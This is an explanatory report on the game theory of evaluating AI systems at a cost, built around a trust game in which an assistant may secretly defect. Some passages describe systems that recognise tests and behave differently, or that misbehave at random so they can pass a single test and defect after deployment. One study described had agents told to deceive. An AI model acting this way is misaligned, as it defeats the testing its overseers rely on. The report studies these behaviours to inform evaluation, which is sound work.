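# Whether cheaper evaluation can lower welfare, and how developers set its cost

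## What an evaluation cost is, and why cheaper information can hurt in a game

An evaluation cost is what one party must give up to find out how another party's system will behave before relying on it. The cost can be money, computing time, staff hours or delay, as long as it is converted into the same units as everything else at stake. A developer who knows that others can examine its system may build a different one, so studying the effects of a change in this cost requires game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do.

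*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes Alice, who has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company, Bobble, offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant does its job, Alice and Bobble split a $50,000 profit. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. Alice can't tell, so she leaves her money in the bank and both sides miss the profit. Bobble then shares part of the source code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and see what it will do. This $7,000 is the evaluation cost, *c*. Alice is the evaluator and Bobble is the developer.

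Suppose that better tools lower the price of an inspection to $700. In this trust game, a cheap enough inspection can leave both sides better off than no inspection at all. But a lower price does not always benefit the person who inspects, even though she can always decline to inspect, as a market with two firms shows.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and commitment in one small market

Two firms sell the same good at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. One firm plays the developer's role, because its choice may become visible, and can make 4 or 6 units. The other plays the evaluator's role and can make 4 or 3 units. Each cell gives the evaluator's profit first and the developer's second.

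| | Developer makes 4 | Developer makes 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator makes 4** | 16, 16 | 8, 12 |
| **Evaluator makes 3** | 15, 20 | 9, 18 |

These profits are the players' *payoffs*. A player's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other does. If the developer makes 4, the evaluator's best response is 4, earning 16 rather than 15. If the developer makes 6, it is 3, earning 9 rather than 8. The developer earns more by making 4, whichever row the evaluator chooses. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. When the firms choose at the same time, this game has just one, in which both make 4 and each earns 16. A firm plays a *pure strategy* if it picks one quantity for certain, and a *mixed strategy* if it picks at random, making 4 with some probability and its other quantity otherwise. Some games,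 such as rock-paper-scissors, have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies.

Now suppose the evaluator sees the developer's output before choosing its own. If the developer makes 4, the evaluator's best response is also 4, and the developer earns 16. If the developer makes 6, the evaluator's best response is to cut back to 3, and the developer earns 18. The developer therefore makes 6. It gains the power of *commitment* because the evaluator observes its output and has to respond to it. The evaluator has the same options as before and more information, but its profit drops from 16 to 9. This example is a simplified version, with numbers added, of the duopoly that *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses to show that a player can lose by learning more.

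Whether information has lowered welfare here depends on what one measures. The evaluator's payoff falls by 7, while the developer's rises by 2. A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and a strict one makes every party better off. Neither the move from (16, 16) to (9, 18) nor the move back qualifies. A move from (9, 18) to (15, 20) would be a strict Pareto improvement, but (15, 20) is not stable, because an evaluator who saw the developer make 4 would make 4 as well. *Total welfare*, the sum of the payoffs after costs, falls from 32 to 27. If the developer had gained 10 instead of 2, total welfare would have risen even though the evaluator still lost 7.

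Whether welfare falls also depends on who is counted. Total output in the market rises from 8 to 9 and the price falls from 4 to 3, so the buyers gain. The usual measure of their benefit, which is half the square of total output for this demand curve, rises from 32 to 40.5. When the buyers are counted, total welfare rises from 64 to 67.5. Anyone who wants outsiders to count has to include them as parties in the game.

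### Why free information cannot harm a lone decision-maker

Suppose a coin toss replaces the developer's choice in the same table, so that rival output is 4 units after heads and 6 after tails. Nothing the evaluator does or knows affects the toss. Without looking, the evaluator expects 12 whichever quantity it makes. If it looks first, it makes 4 after heads and 3 after tails, and expects (16 + 9)/2 = 12.5. The difference of 0.5 is the *value of information*, which is how much the evaluator's expected payoff would rise if it knew the other side's choice, before subtracting the cost of finding out. Looking is worthwhile if *c* is below 0.5, and if *c* is zero, looking can only help.

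The statistician I. J. Good gave the general proof in a short note of 1967, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets it out and finds a version in unpublished pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Let *a* range over the available acts, *s* over the possible states of the world and *e* over the possible results of an observation, with *P* for probability and *U* for the payoff. Deciding now is worth

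$$\max_a \sum_e \sum_s P(e \mid s)\,P(s)\,U(a,s),$$

and deciding after the observation is worth

$$\sum_e \max_a \sum_s P(e \mid s)\,P(s)\,U(a,s).$$

The formulas differ only in the order of the first two operations. Someone who waits can pick the best act for each result, instead of one act for every result, so their expected payoff is never lower than if they decided now, and it is higher unless a single act is best whatever the result. Bertschinger and colleagues summarise the standard reading of a related work, Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), as showing that adding random noise to an observation cannot raise the expected payoff of a decision-maker who plays against nature alone. These results hold in expectation, so a true observation can still lead to a bad choice on a particular occasion.

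Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Leonard Savage's statement of the intuition: "the person is free to ignore the observation." The proof, however, depends on premises that Skyrms lists. The person must expect to learn properly from the result and then to choose well, and making the observation must not change the state of the world. Skyrms illustrates the failure of this last premise with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is dry.

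Wheeler argues that the theorem can fail even for a lone decision-maker, if that person's uncertainty is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Skyrms shows that it also fails in a version of decision theory that treats one's own acts as evidence about the world. The models of costly evaluation use ordinary expected payoffs, so neither exception explains the evaluator's loss in the market.

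### Why the argument fails in a game

This happens because the developer's choice depended on whether the evaluator could look. The developer made 4 for certain when the evaluator could not look, and 6 for certain when it could. The theorem assumes that the ability to observe does not change what is observed. That assumption holds for a coin toss, but it fails when a developer stands to gain or lose from being observed, because the developer will take that into account.

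The evaluator could follow Savage's advice and ignore what it sees, but this helps only if the developer believes it will. If the developer were convinced that the evaluator would make 4 units whatever happened, it would return to 4 and both would earn 16 again. But once the developer has made 6, the evaluator earns 8 by sticking to 4 and 9 by giving way. The developer can work this out, so it has no reason to believe the evaluator's announcement. A promise not to look is no more credible if looking is cheap and nobody can check whether the evaluator has looked. The evaluator therefore needs a way to commit itself. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) studies a different sort of game, in which an informed party sends messages to a receiver who then acts, but its results point the same way. It proves that information cannot hurt a receiver who can commit in advance to a way of responding, while full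 transparency can hurt one who cannot. The response she would commit to is one she would rather abandon once she knows whom she is facing.

In the market example, the evaluator has to look. If looking is optional, the old equilibrium may still exist, but a worse one may exist too. Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation can hurt the party who simulates even when it is free and voluntary.

Cheaper information does not necessarily do harm just because the other side reacts to it. Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, study games in which one player can pay an "oracle" for a chance of learning the other's action. In their first example, the buyer wins 1 from the other player if both pick the first option, 2 if both pick the second, and nothing otherwise. With no oracle, each picks the first option two thirds of the time.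 Once information is cheap enough, the buyer settles on a 50 per cent chance of an answer and buys no more as the price falls further. Instead, the watched player picks the first option more often, because it loses less there if caught. The buyer is still no worse off than without the oracle. It expects 1 minus its payment, which never exceeds a third, compared with two thirds before. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins the other loses, and here the watched player's caution only limits the buyer's gain.

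Outside zero-sum games, the reaction can leave every player worse off. Wheeler works through an example by the economist Martin Osborne in which neither player knows which of two equally likely states is the true one. The second player has a safe option that does tolerably well in both states, the first player picks the action that goes well with it, and each gets 2. Now suppose the second player learns the state and the first player knows this. The second player will switch to whichever risky option fits the state, which would leave the first player with 0. The first player therefore chooses an action that guarantees 1, and the second player gets at most 1.5. If the second player had learned the state in secret, the first player would not have changed actions and the second would have received 3, so the harm comes from the first player knowing that the second is informed.

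Neyman (1991) argues in *The Positive Value of Information* that examples of harmful information compare the equilibria of two different games, when the comparison should be made inside one larger game that contains both situations. In that larger game, a player whose information alone improves cannot be worse off in equilibrium. Osborne's example is consistent with this, since the secret version improves only one player's information. But a firm usually knows when its product becomes cheaper to evaluate. Publishing source code or releasing a new testing tool moves the parties from one game to another, so in these cases the comparison Neyman objects to is the relevant one.

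No general rule determines whether more information helps or hurts the players, so one has to look at the particular game. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, find examples in which information benefits all the players, only the one who receives it, only the one who does not, or nobody. The only class of games without these surprises is zero-sum games in which the players hold common beliefs. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, describe a general class of situations in which every player benefits from more information.

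### What the evaluator buys, and who sets the price

"Looking" can mean several activities that reveal different things. *Simulation*, as the 2023 paper models it, means running the system on the situation at hand to learn the exact action it will take. The model assumes that the system cannot tell a simulation from the real occasion, or at least cannot act on the difference. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) calls this *pure-strategy simulation* and distinguishes it from *mixed-strategy simulation*, which reveals only the probabilities with which the system will act. Against a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors at random, a player who uses pure-strategy simulation wins every round, while one who uses mixed-strategy simulation learns only that each move has a probability of one third, which doesn't help.

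Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, define *testing* as drawing conclusions from examples of behaviour. They stress that it assumes behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars broke that assumption with software that recognised an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. *Inspection* means reading the source code or other records of how a system works and reasoning from them to how it will behave. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property on every input the proof covers, but it doesn't cover properties nobody thought to state. Each method has its own cost, and even if testing becomes ten times cheaper, the cost of learning what the system will in fact do may stay the same.

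The evaluation cost *c* is *fixed* if it depends on factors outside the model that neither player can change, such as the state of the tools or the price of computing, and *chosen* if it results from a decision by one of the players. Kovařík and colleagues treat the cost as fixed in their 2024 paper, but they note that the developer may well have some influence over it. A developer at odds with the evaluator might withhold details or deliberately obfuscate the design, and one that wants the evaluator's trust might make the system easier to understand or pay part of the cost. They doubt that the developer could reduce the cost to zero, because a subsidized evaluator will be tempted to do less analysis and keep some of the money. In the two-firm market, the developer would gladly publish its output, but the evaluator would pay up to 7 to be reliably prevented from learning it.

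To judge a real case, an analyst can start with the *base game*, the interaction as it would go if nobody could evaluate anything. The *simulation game* adds one action for the evaluator, which is to pay *c*, learn what the system will do, and respond in the best way. The analyst then solves the simulation game for each value of *c* and keeps track of every equilibrium because, as Bertschinger and colleagues point out, when a game has several, a comparison of "before" and "after" depends on which pair one picks. The next step is to compare the evaluator's payoff, both parties' payoffs and total welfare across costs. After that, the analyst checks whether the available evaluation reveals as much as the model assumes, and how people outside the original pair respond once the information is cheap. The developer's choice of cost comes last, since a developer cannot tell which cost suits it until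 it knows what would happen at each.

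## Writing down the interaction and solving it for each evaluation cost

To solve a game for each evaluation cost, an analyst first has to turn the option to look into a row of the payoff table. Kovařík and colleagues start from any base game in which the evaluator picks an action *a* from a finite list, the developer picks *b* from another, and the payoffs are $u_1(a,b)$ for the evaluator and $u_2(a,b)$ for the developer. They then give the evaluator one more action, *S*, for "simulate". If the developer has chosen *b*, and $a^*$ is the evaluator's best response to *b*, the payoffs from simulating are

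$$u_1(S,b) = u_1(a^*,b) - c, \qquad u_2(S,b) = u_2(a^*,b).$$

The evaluator gets its highest possible payoff against *b*, minus the cost, and the developer gets its own payoff from that response. The other rows don't change, so the simulation game is an ordinary table with one extra row. If two responses are equally good for the evaluator but not for the developer, the analyst has to specify which one the evaluator picks. Once that choice is fixed, the general results on how equilibria change with the cost hold with or without ties. The theorem on trust games and the fast method for larger tables, both described below, require games without ties.

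The value of information also takes a definite form. Write $\pi(b)$ for the probability with which the developer plays *b*. Then

$$\text{VoI}(\pi) = \sum_b \pi(b)\,\max_a u_1(a,b) \;-\; \max_a \sum_b \pi(b)\,u_1(a,b).$$

This is the difference between the two quantities in Good's proof, with the developer's mixed strategy in place of the chances of nature, and it is never negative. An evaluator that simulates gets the best payoff it could get without simulating, plus the value of information, minus *c*. It therefore simulates for certain if the value of information exceeds *c*, never simulates if the value is less than *c*, and can randomise only if the two are equal. The developer may have an interest in making them equal, because it chooses π.

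### What the model takes for granted

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the forecast is always correct and includes the result of any random draw the system will make. They also assume that only the evaluator can simulate, and that the system in the sandbox is the one the evaluator later deals with, so Bobble has not handed over fake source code or changed the code afterwards. After simulating, the evaluator always plays its best response to what it saw, so it cannot threaten to refuse the deal over a fault that would still leave the deal worth taking.

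The assumption most likely to fail is that the system cannot react to being simulated. Kovařík and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach and expect the assumption to become harder to satisfy as AI agents grow more capable and situations more complicated.

Even a system that cannot tell a test from deployment may get through a test if it randomises its behaviour each time. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) includes a family of problems in which a simulator may test an agent several times in a row and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. One bad act during testing ends the game, by default with a payoff of zero. With Bobble's payoffs, the system gets 25 for behaving well once deployed and 150 for behaving badly. If there is exactly one test and the system misbehaves with probability *x* on every occasion, its expected payoff is (1 − *x*)(25 + 125*x*).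 This is highest at *x* = 0.4, where it is 45, compared with 25 for a system that always behaves well. One test does not deter the system, because passing it does not determine what the system will do next. With five tests, the best choice of *x* is zero. In the simulation game, one simulation is enough because it reveals the action the system will then take. The 2026 paper also allows for several scenarios, and an agent may then behave well in one because it hopes to behave badly in another after deployment.

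### The trust game at every cost

With the exact forecast in place, Alice's decision about Bobble's assistant becomes the following table, in thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first.

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 25 − *c*, 25 | −*c*, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. If she trusted with any positive probability, Bobble would do best by always defecting, and she would then do better by walking out. Bobble defects with a probability of at least 1/5, because below that Alice's expected payoff from trusting would be above zero. Both players get zero.

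Now restore the last row and look for an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes simulates. She cannot do it every time, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she would be paying to learn what she already knew. Nor can she divide her time between simulating and walking out, since that too would make Bobble cooperate for certain, and she should then simply trust it. She has to mix simulation with blind trust, and she will do so only if the two pay the same. If Bobble defects with probability *q*, this requires

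$$25 - 125q = 25(1-q) - c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{c}{100}.$$

Bobble must also be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. It gets 25 from cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. If it defects, it gets 150 when she trusts it without simulating and nothing when she simulates. If she simulates with probability *p*, then 25 = 150(1 − *p*), so *p* = 5/6. Alice's expected payoff is 25 − 1.25*c* and Bobble's is 25. This equilibrium exists for costs up to 20, where Alice's payoff reaches zero and she would do equally well by walking out.

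| Cost *c* | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7% | 5/6 | 24.13 | 25 | 49.13 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 | 41.25 |
| 14 | 14% | 5/6 | 7.50 | 25 | 32.50 |
| 20 | 20% | 5/6 | 0 | 25 | 25.00 |

At the original price of $7,000, both sides do better than in the base game, by $16,250 and $25,000. Bobble defects in about seven engagements out of a hundred and is caught in all but about one of them. When the price falls to $700, Alice gains nearly $8,000 more and Bobble gains nothing more. Two thirds of Alice's loss from a higher price is the programmer's fees, which she pays five times out of six. The other third comes from Bobble's defections, which become more frequent as evaluation gets more expensive.

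But the simulation game has another family of equilibria, in which Alice walks out without simulating and both get zero. If she expects Bobble to defect, a simulation will cost her *c* and probably confirm this. If she is going to walk out anyway, Bobble loses nothing by having a dishonest assistant. These beliefs support each other as long as the probability Alice gives to cooperation is no more than *c*/25, which is 28 per cent at a price of $7,000 and 2.8 per cent at $700. Cheaper simulation therefore doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, but it makes leaving it easier, because Alice needs only a little optimism to simulate at the lower price. The calculation that shows both sides gaining assumes that they already expect the better equilibrium, and the payoffs don't guarantee that they will.

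### How the equilibria move as the cost changes

Kovařík and colleagues prove that several features of this example hold in every finite game. If somebody pays the evaluator to simulate, so that *c* is negative, the evaluator always simulates. The developer then knows that the evaluator will see its action and respond, so it chooses the action that is best for itself given that response. Economists call a player in this position a Stackelberg leader. The subsidy thus lets the developer commit to an action, which in the trust game removes the walk-out equilibrium and leaves Bobble cooperating for certain. When *c* is exactly zero, other equilibria can still exist, because an evaluator who expects to learn nothing useful may choose not to simulate.

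No evaluator will simulate when the cost exceeds the most the information could be worth. That maximum is no greater than the evaluator's highest payoff in the table minus the payoff it can guarantee itself, which for Alice is 25 − 0 = 25. Above that cost, the simulation game has the same equilibria as the base game. The actual threshold may be lower. In the trust game it is 20, because the value of information peaks there, when Bobble defects one time in five.

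The set of equilibria changes abruptly at a finite number of costs between the extremes, called *breakpoints*. Between two neighbouring breakpoints, the evaluator's strategy in each equilibrium stays constant while the developer's changes linearly with *c*, because each player randomises so as to keep the other indifferent. The cost of simulation does not enter the developer's payoffs, so the evaluator's mixture that keeps the developer indifferent is the same at every cost. It does enter the evaluator's payoffs, so the developer's mixture has to change with the cost to keep the evaluator indifferent.

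Alice simulates five times out of six whether the programmer charges $700 or $19,000, but Bobble cheats less often at the lower price. Someone who judges a new testing tool by how many more evaluations people run could therefore conclude that it had no effect, even though it had made developers more honest. The developer's payoff also stays constant between breakpoints, which matters once the developer can influence the cost.

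The equilibria of the base game reappear one by one as the cost rises, because each is an equilibrium of the simulation game exactly when *c* is at least as high as the value of information in it. For example, if Bobble defects half the time and Alice walks out, knowing Bobble's choice would be worth 12.5 to her, so this equilibrium exists only at costs of 12.5 or more. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the evaluator already knows what the developer will do, so the value of information is zero. Cheaper evaluation therefore never removes a pure-strategy equilibrium of the base game, good or bad, unless the cost falls below zero. A large game can have many breakpoints. Kovařík and colleagues construct one in which two friends try to meet at one of *n* cafés. Almost every subset of the cafés yields a mixed equilibrium with its own breakpoint, so ten cafés produce about a thousand breakpoints.

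Game theorists have known much of this pattern since they began to study *inspection games* in the 1960s, at first for arms control. In a simple version, an inspector can check, at cost *c*, whether a party is keeping its promise to comply. A party that cheats gains *g* if the inspector stays away and loses *f* if the inspector comes. The inspector loses *L* if cheating goes undetected. In equilibrium the inspector checks with probability *g*/(*g* + *f*) and the party cheats with probability *c*/*L*. For Bobble *g* is 125 and *f* is 25, and for Alice *L* is 100, so the probability of checking is again 5/6 and the probability of cheating is again *c*/100. Raising *f* reduces inspections but not cheating, while lowering *c* reduces cheating but not inspections. Unlike Alice, the inspector in this simple game cannot end the relationship, so the game has only the mixed equilibrium. Using it for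 a case where the evaluator can refuse to deal would miss the equilibrium in which the two sides never deal.

### When cheap evaluation helps both sides

The best general argument for cheaper evaluation is a theorem about games that resemble Alice's. An *optimal commitment* is an action that is best for the developer when the evaluator sees it and responds. Kovařík and colleagues define a *generalised trust game* as one in which every outcome of an optimal commitment is strictly better for both players than every equilibrium of the base game. In such a game, the players miss a better result only because the evaluator cannot rely on the developer to do what it would gladly commit to. Alice's game meets this definition because both players prefer (25, 25) to (0, 0). The two-firm market fails it because commitment leads to (9, 18), which gives the evaluator 9 instead of the 16 it gets without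 commitment.

The theorem covers every generalised trust game without the ties mentioned above. For all sufficiently low costs, the simulation game has an equilibrium in which the evaluator simulates with positive probability and both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the base game.

The proof constructs the equilibrium. Let *b* be the developer's optimal commitment and *a* the evaluator's best response to it. The pair (*a*, *b*) is strictly better than every equilibrium of the base game, so it cannot be one itself. The evaluator is already giving a best response, so the developer must have some deviation *d* that gives it a higher payoff than *b* when the evaluator plays *a* without simulating. If the evaluator does simulate, *d* gives the developer a lower payoff than *b*, because *b* is its best commitment. Some mixture of *a* and simulation therefore makes the developer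 indifferent between *b* and *d*. If there are several such deviations, the mixture depends on the one with the largest ratio of the developer's gain when the evaluator does not simulate to its loss when the evaluator does. For Bobble this ratio is 125 to 25, or 5, so the evaluator has to simulate with probability 5/(5 + 1).

It remains to make the evaluator willing to mix. Playing *a* is not a best response to *d*. If it were, the developer could commit openly to *d* and earn more than from *b*, which contradicts the choice of *b*. So every bit of probability on *d* gives the evaluator a reason to look, and a probability proportional to *c* makes looking worth exactly what it costs. As *c* approaches zero, the developer's deviations become vanishingly rare, and both payoffs approach those of (*a*, *b*). Since those are better than anything in the base game by a definite margin, they stay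 better once the cost is low enough. (If the developer has several optimal commitments that call for different responses, a similar argument gives an equilibrium in which the evaluator always looks.)

This result is strong because it doesn't depend on special numbers or the developer's goodwill. But it compares cheap evaluation with none, and doesn't show that every reduction in the cost will help. How low the cost must be depends on the game, and can be found by solving it. The theorem also guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists. Alice's game meets all the theorem's conditions and still has the equilibrium in which she walks out.

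The restriction to a finite list of actions matters because the good equilibrium depends on the developer randomising. If Alice were certain that Bobble would cooperate, she would not incur the cost of checking, and then Bobble would defect. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, report an earlier result of Várdy's for finite two-player games in general. If observing the first mover's action has any cost, the first mover loses the power of commitment in every pure-strategy equilibrium, but regains it in mixed strategies if the cost is low.

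*The Fragility of Commitment* also describes contests in which randomising cannot preserve the advantage of moving first. Two pressure groups spend money to win a favourable law, and each can spend any amount. Each group's expected payoff has a single peak, so randomising between two amounts is always worse than choosing the best single amount. The first group therefore chooses one amount, and the second can work out what it is and never pays to see it. The result is the same as if both had moved at once, however small the cost of looking. The paper extends this finding to firms that choose quantities in turn and to price competition between differentiated products. The two-firm market is a quantity game of this sort, but limiting each firm to two choices changes the answer. An analyst who reduces a continuous choice, such as how much to spend on safety, to two options may therefore find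 an effect of cheap evaluation that the real interaction lacks.

The same paper finds that the power of commitment returns when players are not fully rational, for example when they choose better options more often than worse ones but not always. Morgan and Várdy find that it also survives when the second mover observes a result that depends partly on luck. A long jumper who watches a rival's jump learns the distance, which nobody could have deduced from the rival's effort. Watching is therefore worth a small fee even if the rival's strategy is perfectly predictable. An evaluation of a system that its developer cannot fully predict is closer to this case than to the lobbying contest.

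### Experiments with readable strategies

In two recent studies, AI systems play games in which each side can read the other's strategy. The studies build on Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that can read its opponent's code before acting.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, had players submit short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, alone decides whether to split a sum of 60 equally or take it all. The decision can depend on what the recipient would do as dictator, according to the recipient's document. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, read both documents and made the decision for all 81 ordered pairings of nine strategies, including each strategy with itself. Mirror, which shares with those who would share with it, scored highest, with 59.06 on a scale where each extra unit of money counts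 for less. A strategy that always shares scored 48.08, and Selfish, which always takes, came last with 40.43. When two other models repeated the exercise, they matched at least 96 per cent of the original decisions.

These results fit the idea behind the theorem that a player does well by being visibly willing to cooperate. They also raise the same problem of which equilibrium the players reach. If everyone submits Selfish, nobody gains by switching, so universal taking remains a Nash equilibrium. Glass replies that a sensible entrant would still avoid Selfish, because another strategy in the pool never does worse against any opponent and sometimes does better. That reply does not work for Alice and Bobble, because defecting earns Bobble 150 instead of 25 whenever Alice trusts without looking. The walk-out equilibrium is therefore harder to dismiss.

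In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used actual code, and first tested how well language models can predict a program's behaviour by reading it. The models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to exploit the other although both do better by cooperating, and predicted whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs' names gave nothing away, and 84 per cent when the researchers had also scrambled every other name in the code. Programs that involve chance were harder to predict. Models have improved since, but o4-mini was wrong about one program in eight even with the complete source code, which is some way from exact prediction.

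Agents based on another model, Kimi-K2, then wrote programs to play against each other, in ten separate runs with ten rounds of rewriting each. Some agents aimed only for a high score, some for a high score without deception, and some were told to deceive when that would raise their score. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the resulting scores to calculate which types would spread in a large population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain score-maximisers displaced both other types, so readable code did not make cooperation win in general.

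Neither study tests the theorem, because neither imposed a cost on reading. They therefore leave untested the predictions that depend on the cost, such as a constant rate of simulation and a rate of defection proportional to *c*. Both players could also read each other, whereas Bobble cannot inspect Alice. In the study with code, the agents saw the program their opponent had used in the previous round, which the opponent could since have rewritten. They also met the same opponent repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation without any transparency. Even though reading had no cost, their programs examined the opponent's code much less after the first round, as the agents came to rely on the record of earlier play. An experiment closer to the theorem would have strangers meet once, let only one of them inspect the other, and vary the cost of inspection.

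### Solving larger games

The trust game is small enough to solve by hand. For bigger tables, Kovařík and colleagues give a fast method that works if the payoffs are *generic*, which in practice means that no two payoffs or relevant ratios of payoffs coincide, and if the cost is positive but below the first breakpoint. Under those conditions, every equilibrium is either pure or has each player mixing exactly two actions. The evaluator mixes some action *a* with simulation, and the developer mixes a usual action *b* with a deviation *d*. To find all the equilibria:

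1. Find each player's best response to every action of the other. Any pair of actions that are best responses to each other is a pure equilibrium.
2. Pair each developer action *b* with the evaluator's best response *a*. If the same *a* appears in several pairs, keep only the pair the developer likes best.
3. For each remaining pair, look for deviations *d* that gain the developer something if the evaluator does not look and lose it something if the evaluator does. Keep the one with the highest ratio of gain to loss. Do the same for deviations that lose when the evaluator does not look and gain when it does.
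4. For each combination of *a*, *b* and *d*, find the probabilities that make both players indifferent, and check that no other action would pay either of them more.

The work grows only in proportion to the number of cells in the table.

In the two-firm market, the evaluator's best response to an output of 4 is 4, and its best response to 6 is 3. This gives two pairs to examine, (4, 4) and (3, 6), with the evaluator's output listed first. At (4, 4) the developer earns 16. If it makes 6 instead, it earns 12 when the evaluator does not look and 18 when it does, so it is indifferent if the evaluator looks two thirds of the time. At (3, 6) the developer earns 18. If it makes 4 instead, it earns 20 when the evaluator does not look and 16 when it does, so it is indifferent if the evaluator looks half the time. In both cases the developer deviates with probability *c*. Together with the pure equilibrium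 in which both make 4, these give the game three equilibria at every cost between 0 and 0.5. In the mixed equilibrium built on (3, 6), the developer earns 18, as much as if it could commit publicly to its output, so it regains the first mover's advantage.

This method relies on generic payoffs. The trust game lacks them because walking out gives Alice and Bobble zero whatever Bobble has done, so it has a whole range of walk-out equilibria instead of one or two. Many real interactions include a similar option to refuse. Kovařík and colleagues prove that without generic payoffs, a game with cheap simulation can be as hard to solve as any game of similar size. Their proof places an arbitrary game at the point where the evaluator has trusted and the developer has defected. The method also finds only the equilibria that exist with cheap evaluation. Judging whether evaluation has helped requires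 the equilibria of the base game too, and there is no comparable shortcut for finding those.

Deciding whether simulation helps is hard in general. Kovařík and colleagues ask whether simulation adds an equilibrium in which both players do at least as well as in every equilibrium of the base game. They prove that this problem is *co-NP-hard*, which means that no algorithm can settle every case in time polynomial in the size of the table, unless P = NP. The proof uses a known hard problem, determining whether a game *G* has an equilibrium that gives the evaluator more than some amount *x*. It constructs a larger game in which the evaluator and the developer vote on whether to play *G*. Without simulation, the developer always votes to play, and the outcomes are the equilibria of *G*. With simulation, the developer votes against, and the evaluator gets exactly *x*. Simulation is then an improvement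 only if *G* has no equilibrium worth more than *x* to the evaluator, so anyone who could quickly tell whether simulation helps could also quickly solve the hard problem. For a table with a handful of actions on each side, a computer can list every equilibrium with and without evaluation and compare them. For large games, an analyst has to rely on special structure, such as the conditions of a generalised trust game.

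## Finding the cases in which a lower cost harms one side or both

Alice and Bobble gain from cheap simulation because their only problem is that she can't rely on the assistant. Kovařík and colleagues also describe games in which an evaluator who knows the developer's choice would rob the developer or have to give way to it. They state the payoffs and which costs each player would prefer, but mostly do not solve these games at each cost. The equilibrium figures below are this report's calculations from those payoffs, except where credited to the paper.

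### A partner who can steal the password

In the Joint Project game, the evaluator proposes a start-up. If the developer accepts, the business succeeds and each side earns 100. The developer then locks its profits in a savings account with a four-letter password, one of 456,976 possibilities. The evaluator can leave the account alone or try to guess the password. A correct guess gives the evaluator 200 and the developer −10. A wrong guess sends the evaluator to jail, for a payoff of −999, and gives the developer 123, which includes 23 for the pleasure of seeing the evaluator jailed. The paper gives no payoffs for refusing the project, so we assume both sides get zero.

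| | Developer refuses | Developer accepts, with a random password |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator leaves the account alone** | 0, 0 | 100, 100 |
| **Evaluator guesses blindly** | 0, 0 | about −999, 123 |
| **Evaluator simulates** | −*c*, 0 | 200 − *c*, −10 |

Without simulation, the password protects the developer, so the developer accepts and both sides get 100. Simulation reveals the password, because a forecast in this model includes the result of any random draw. Knowing the password would raise the evaluator's payoff from 100 to 200, so the value of information is 100. The collaboration is safe if simulation costs more than 100.

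Kovařík and colleagues say informally that with cheap enough simulation the evaluator would steal the money, and that the developer, expecting this, would not agree to collaborate. The exact equilibrium is slightly different. If the developer always refused, the evaluator would have nothing to steal and would not pay to simulate, and the developer could then safely accept. Both sides therefore have to randomise. Let the developer accept with probability *a* and the evaluator simulate with probability *p*. The evaluator is indifferent between simulating and leaving the account alone, and the developer between accepting and refusing, if

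$$100a = 200a - c \qquad\text{and}\qquad 100(1-p) - 10p = 0.$$

This gives *a* = *c*/100 and *p* = 10/11. The evaluator's payoff is 100*a*, which equals *c*, and the developer's is zero.

| Cost *c* | Developer accepts | Evaluator's payoff | Developer's payoff | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 100 | always | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 99 | 99% | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
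| 0 | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every measure of welfare falls in this case. The developer loses everything as soon as the cost drops below 100. The evaluator's loss starts small and grows by one unit for each unit that simulation gets cheaper, so the evaluator would lose income if it lobbied successfully for better tools.

As the cost of evaluation falls, the main source of the loss shifts from simulation fees to projects that are never built. At a cost of 99, total welfare is 101 lower than before, and simulation fees account for 90 of that. The developer still accepts almost every time, so the businesses still get built, but the evaluator spends nearly everything it steals on finding the password. At a cost of 10, the total loss is 190, of which fees account for only 9 and missing projects for 180. Someone who counted only spending on evaluation would wrongly conclude that the loss had nearly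 disappeared.

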